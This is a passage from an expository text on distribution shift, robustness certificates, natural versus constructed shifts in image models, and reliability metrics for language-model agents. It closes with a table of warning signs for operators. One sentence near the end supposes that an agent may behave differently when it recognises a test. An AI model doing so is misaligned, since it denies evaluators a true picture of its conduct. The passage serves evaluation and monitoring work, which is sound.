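Suppose the agent in the running example believes that the probability of a fault, p, is 0.03. Proceeding is worth 7 and checking is worth 5, so the agent proceeds. In use, 0.5% of tasks look routine but belong to a context that nobody listed, in which the agent loses 10,000 if it proceeds and earns the usual 5 if it checks. Proceeding is now worth

0.965 × 10 − 0.03 × 90 − 0.005 × 10,000 = −43.05.

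The total variation distance is only 0.005. With the old range of 100, the bound on the fall in expected utility was 0.5. The correct range of 10,010 gives a bound of 50.05, which is exactly how much expected utility fell.

The agent's beliefs didn't change, so its action didn't either. A certificate that it would keep proceeding for any perturbation of its beliefs smaller than 0.02 therefore held throughout. The certificate also implied zero regret if the true distribution was within 0.02 of those beliefs, which was badly wrong, because the agent's regret was 48.05. With the correct range, proceeding is sure to stay best only within a distance of 2/10,010, or about 0.0002, and the actual shift was 25 times as large.

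Until the first task of the new kind, the agent earns about 6.98 per task on average, so close to the 7 the operator expected that its earnings give no warning. A trial of 100 tasks has a 61% chance of containing none of the new kind.

A long record without incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem. After n tasks without a given event, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/n. Suppose the event would reduce utility by 10,000. To show that it lowers expected utility by less than 0.5 per task, the operator would need about 60,000 tasks without it, all under the conditions the agent will face later.

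A backup can limit the damage even when the probability is unknown. If it caps any loss at 500, the unlisted context lowers expected utility by at most 0.005 × 510 = 2.55, whatever that context turns out to be.

### From constructed perturbations to natural shifts

Natural changes are often far larger than the perturbations that certificates cover. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how far some mild changes move a photograph in Euclidean distance. Making it 10% brighter moved it by about 18, and rotating it by two degrees moved it by 15 to 51, depending on the dataset. The ImageNet certificates described earlier covered distances of at most 1.

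Euclidean distance was also a poor guide to the effect on the network. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images half as far as brightening did, but it changed 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening. So we need experiments to find out whether robustness to constructed perturbations helps with natural shifts.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of constructed and natural shifts on 204 ImageNet models, using 213 test conditions. The constructed shifts included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial changes. For natural shifts, they used unmodified images from other sources, such as a second test set collected to match the original.

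Accuracy after a shift is misleading on its own. In Taori and colleagues' example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate after the shift, but only because it started higher. They therefore define *effective robustness* as a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy predicted by its ordinary test score, using the trend among standard models. They define *relative robustness* as how much a technique raises a model's accuracy after the shift. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

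Few models were more accurate under natural shifts than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the second ImageNet test set almost perfectly, while robustness to constructed shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but even then the largest gains in effective robustness among accurate models were only about 1 to 2 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

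Models trained against small adversarial changes did better on neighbouring video frames, where natural changes are also small, than expected from their accuracy on unshifted images. This gain, called effective robustness, averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative on both, so the training had made them less accurate on the shifted frames than comparable models without it.

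Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) asked a different question in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained networks to resist small attacks on several kinds of images, then attacked them on a kind that was not used in training. The table shows the percentage of images the networks labelled correctly before and after attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

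| Dataset | Training kinds, no attack | Training kinds, attacked | New kind, no attack | New kind, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 4.0 |

Networks with ordinary training scored below 1% under attack on every new kind, so much of the added robustness carried over on the first three datasets. Alhamoud and colleagues found that certified robustness from randomised smoothing also carried over, both for changes to pixels and for deformations such as rotation. This makes sense because a certificate for one input depends on the network and not on where the input came from. A shift can still change how many inputs the network labels correctly with a large enough lead.

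On TerraIncognita, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras, the attacks left 74% of the correct answers intact on the training kinds of image but only 14% on the new kind. Visual similarity was a poor predictor of how well robustness would carry over. Robust training also reduced accuracy on unattacked images of the new kind, from 44.1% to 27.5% on TerraIncognita and from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS.

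These two studies are compatible, because a network used in a new place can remain resistant to small changes and still be wrong more often. An operator is more likely to care about the errors.

More recent work finds constructed tests more informative. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a road scene. Across models, average performance on 15 artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with performance on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real night. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a very strong overall correlation from the same kind of comparison.

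Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones, which seems too strong. They correlated raw scores, and a better model tends to do better on both tests, which is the effect Taori and colleagues tried to remove. Their results support using artificial corruptions to choose between models, at least for snow, but don't show how much performance a given model will lose in real fog.

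*CNS-Bench* (2025) increases each shift gradually and finds that the ranking of models can change with the size of the shift, which a single average score does not show. Constructed images can still be useful for training. In the same work, a network trained on both constructed and ordinary images did better on a real shifted dataset, with no significant drop in performance on the original one.

### When stability says more than confidence

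An operator who can't measure the shift might at least test each prediction by changing the input slightly and checking whether the answer stays the same. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh compared this check with the network's confidence. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur, and combined the stability of the label and of the confidence into one score. They measured how often each method ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

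On unaltered images, the stability score did worse. For one group of networks, it ranked the pair correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. As with the margin certificates, a label changes mainly when the network's lead is small, and the lead is already available from the network's output. Among images with similar leads, the scores for correct and wrong predictions moved by about the same amount, so the check added almost no information.

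Stability was more informative when noise or an attack had corrupted the confidence itself. Under artificial noise, networks were far too confident, and the stability score outperformed the lead by 5 to 11 percentage points. Under small adversarial attacks, the stability score distinguished attacked images from clean ones 83% of the time, compared with 37% for confidence, because the attacks made the networks confident in wrong answers. An attacker who knew about the stability check could evade it, but then only 6% to 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction.

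The gain under noise is harder to use in practice, because it depends on labelled examples that an operator facing a new kind of shift doesn't have. When Kalita and Singh combined stability with confidence, the combination helped on noisy images only if its training data included labelled examples of similar noise. With examples of other kinds of corruption, the gain was close to zero.

Stable predictions can also often be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one network kept its label under 91% of the changes but was right about only 63% of the scans. Part of the cause was a shift in the context distribution. Drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers about them were as stable as any others. Adjusting the outputs for the new frequencies raised the share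 of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53% on average across the networks tested, and removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and stability. This adjustment requires the operator to know or estimate the new frequencies.

### How reliable AI agents are

Agents based on language models face other shifts, such as a reworded request or a tool that returns its results in a new format. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents cope with these shifts. The study, first published in February 2026 and later extended to models released by the middle of the year, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that had no known errors.

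They used twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each of the three robustness metrics is an agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. For one, tools failed at random with a probability of 0.2. For another, they changed details such as field names and date formats. For the third, they reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning.

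Most models scored close to 1 on the first two metrics, but sensitivity to wording varied widely. The latest models generally did somewhat better. Surprisingly, an agent can recover from a broken tool and then fail because of a paraphrase. However, the format changes kept the meaning of the data, and a real database update might not. A score near 1 therefore shows only that the agent can handle the changes in the test.

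These ratios measure performance, not whether the agent keeps choosing the same actions. If rewording makes an agent fail at ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten others, its ratio is still 1. An agent that was rarely right to begin with can also have a ratio of 1.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, and there were almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Two of the robustness metrics were already near their maximum, so the slow progress doesn't show that newer agents handle changed conditions badly. Consistency is a clearer weakness, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

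The metric for consistent outcomes scores an agent (2s − 1)² on a task that it solves in a share s of repeated runs. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. The two are equally accurate, but an operator can give a person the tasks that the first agent always fails. That isn't possible with the second agent, which is equally likely to fail any task.

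Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide an agent that acts safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were minor. But with only 26 customer service tasks, the study could easily miss something as rare as the unlisted context above. Each benchmark also tested the models with only one set of tools and instructions, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

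### Signs an operator could see

An alarm can detect distribution shift without estimating the distance. Kalita and Singh tried several simple signals, calibrating the alarm on some kinds of image corruption and testing it on others. Confidence worked best, with an average accuracy of 94% over shifted and unshifted data. The stability score reached only 72%.

The share of images that can be certified can also signal a shift. Kalita and Singh certified images whose lead exceeded a threshold set on clean data. Corruption reduced the share that qualified from 0.1–3.3% to 0.02–0.8%. None of the certified images changed label under the mild test changes, even though the shift had removed the basis for the guarantee. An operator who watched only for broken certificates would have missed the shift, but the falling share was visible without knowing any correct labels.

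Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, with reworded tasks and altered tools, because an agent's surroundings keep changing after its release. The table lists what an operator could look for.

| Failure | Visible sign | Limit of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The real shift exceeds the radius | Average confidence falls, or fewer inputs qualify for a certificate | Neither shows how large the shift is, and a confident network may hide it |
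| A context is missing from the list | Unknown error codes, missing fields, or a loss outside the expected range | If the new context looks routine, the first sign may be the loss itself |
| Known contexts become more or less common | The agent's predictions no longer match known frequencies | An agent that rarely recognises a context will undercount it |
| An action leads to worse results in the same context | Average utility falls within one context while its frequency stays the same | The operator must record outcomes separately for each context |
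| Predictions are stable but wrong | A person checks a random sample and finds errors | Repeating the prediction reveals nothing |
| An attacker alters the inputs | A confident prediction changes after a slight blur | An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, though with fewer successful attacks |
| The agent is sensitive to wording | Success rates differ between paraphrases of the same task | An average can hide tasks that change in opposite directions |
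| The agent is inconsistent | Repeated runs of one task end differently | Each task needs several runs, in a copy of the system if actions are irreversible |
| Confidence no longer matches accuracy | Fewer than about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right | The operator needs correct answers, which may arrive late |
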